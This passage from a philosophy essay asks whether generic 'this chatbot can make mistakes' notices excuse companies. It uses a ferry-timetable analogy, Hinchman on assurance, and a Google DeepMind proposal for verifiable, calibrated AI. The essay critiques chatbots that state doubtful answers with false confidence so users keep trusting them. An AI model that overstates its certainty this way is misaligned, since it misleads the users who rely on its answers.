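Many chatbots display a notice below the answer that they can make mistakes. Companies have their own reasons to warn people. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of an earlier Model Spec, alongside preventing serious harm to users. But a self-interested warning can still be fair, so its moral force depends on the information it gives the user.

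On Hinchman's account, a speaker can withdraw an assurance by telling the hearer to look the claim up, or withdraw the claim itself by admitting that they may be confused. Both remarks apply to a particular claim, whereas "This chatbot can make mistakes" is a general remark that would be true of any speaker. A harbour master could hang a sign in her office that says "Staff can make mistakes" and still give her word that the last ferry leaves at 8:40. If she had only guessed the time, she couldn't use the sign to deny that she had vouched for it.

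The notice also gives no error rate, so it would be accurate whether the chatbot were wrong once in a thousand answers or six times in ten.

A company could use stronger wording, such as "We do not vouch for any answer on this page." Read literally, this withdraws the assurance, but it conflicts with an invitation to ask questions and rely on the replies. A person who said "The last ferry leaves at 9:40, but I don't know that it does" would sound absurd. A chatbot can display the same claim in large type and the disclaimer in small type at the bottom of the screen without anyone noticing the conflict.

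A clear disclaimer changes what people are entitled to assume, but it doesn't entitle anyone to profit from those he knows still misunderstand. If the man in the navy jacket wore a small badge that read "Not ferry staff", visitors who read it would have less to complain about. But the badge would be a poor excuse if he knew that most of them still took him for staff and he kept guessing at answers for tips.

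A notice shifts some responsibility to the user. Someone who stakes a large sum on a single unchecked answer, after reading that the chatbot makes mistakes, has a weaker complaint than someone who saw no warning. The notice also covers mistakes the company could not have foreseen, such as one caused by a misprint in an official timetable. It excuses the company least when the model's signals marked an answer as doubtful, because the company could then have given a specific warning, and a general one is a poor substitute.

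### What such systems owe their users

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, set a much higher standard than a notice. They write mainly about future AI systems that pursue knowledge and shape what people believe without constant human direction. They start from the view that speakers who invite trust through testimony or advice should be sincere, honest and conscientious, and they extend it to those on whom others depend for knowledge. Their argument therefore doesn't depend much on whether a chatbot can really testify.

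They first ask for competence that others can verify. Before release, experts would test a system against agreed standards in each field, including whether it keeps up with changes. A system that had learned last summer's timetable should recognise that the timetable may have expired.

Competent systems still make mistakes, so Marchal and colleagues want answers that people can check and, if they are wrong, disprove. A system should be able to show its evidence, explain how it chose its sources, and state when its conclusion would no longer hold. In the ferry example, it might add that 9:40 applies only if the summer timetable is still in effect. The visitor could then check that one fact instead of doubting the whole answer.

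They also want systems to behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of their knowledge and revising their views. This standard concerns behaviour, regardless of what happens inside the system. To achieve this, they recommend rewarding models for describing their uncertainty accurately as well as for being right.

Some of the obligations fall on institutions. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide what level of error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and they call for ways to correct mistakes and obtain redress. These could include public logs of major model updates and retractions of false answers. A retraction would help the visitor only if it arrived before 8:40, but it could protect later visitors.

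This is a research proposal, not a commitment by Google. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their demands conflict with one another and with what users want. Extra context can seem pedantic. Long explanations take effort to read, and merely including one can make people trust a system too much.

### What the defence gets right

Constant hedging would serve users badly. In the worked example, the chatbot that hedges all 100 answers saves its user no time, while the one that never hedges saves 100 minutes. If those were the only options, a defender could reasonably choose the second. The critic should concede this but point out that the chatbot that hedges only its doubtful answers does far better than either.

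A real company may not be able to match that chatbot, because the example assumes that the model's signals are well calibrated, and real signals miss many errors. The training that Eikema and colleagues tried on fairly small models closed only about half the gap between uninformative and faithful wording. If a company has done what it reasonably can and its chatbot still confidently gives the wrong time, then, as with the flat tyre on the way to the airport, the visitor is disappointed but nobody has betrayed or exploited them.

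Defenders also point out that users know they are talking to a machine. Most do, and knowing this should stop them from expecting loyalty or concern. But it doesn't tell them how far to trust an answer stated without qualification. People can know that a source is a machine and still expect it to show when it lacks information, as they expect a departures board to go blank when it loses its connection.

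A stronger point is that users can also ask for sources. If the chatbot had linked to the current timetable and the visitor had ignored it, most of the blame would shift to the visitor. But an offer to supply sources on request helps only people who suspect they need them. The company is better placed to know when sources are needed, because it can read the model's signals, which the visitor can't see.

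Finally, a company may say it would lose users if its chatbot sounded less sure than its rivals' chatbots. On Gabriel Wollner's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exploitation is structural when people's position in a system means they must take unfair advantage of others to earn the most they can. That would fit the chatbot market if users do leave chatbots that express uncertainty. Each company's choice would then be easier to understand, though the company would still gain from it. A rule requiring every chatbot to express its uncertainty would remove the excuse, because users who wanted a surer answer couldn't get one from a rival.
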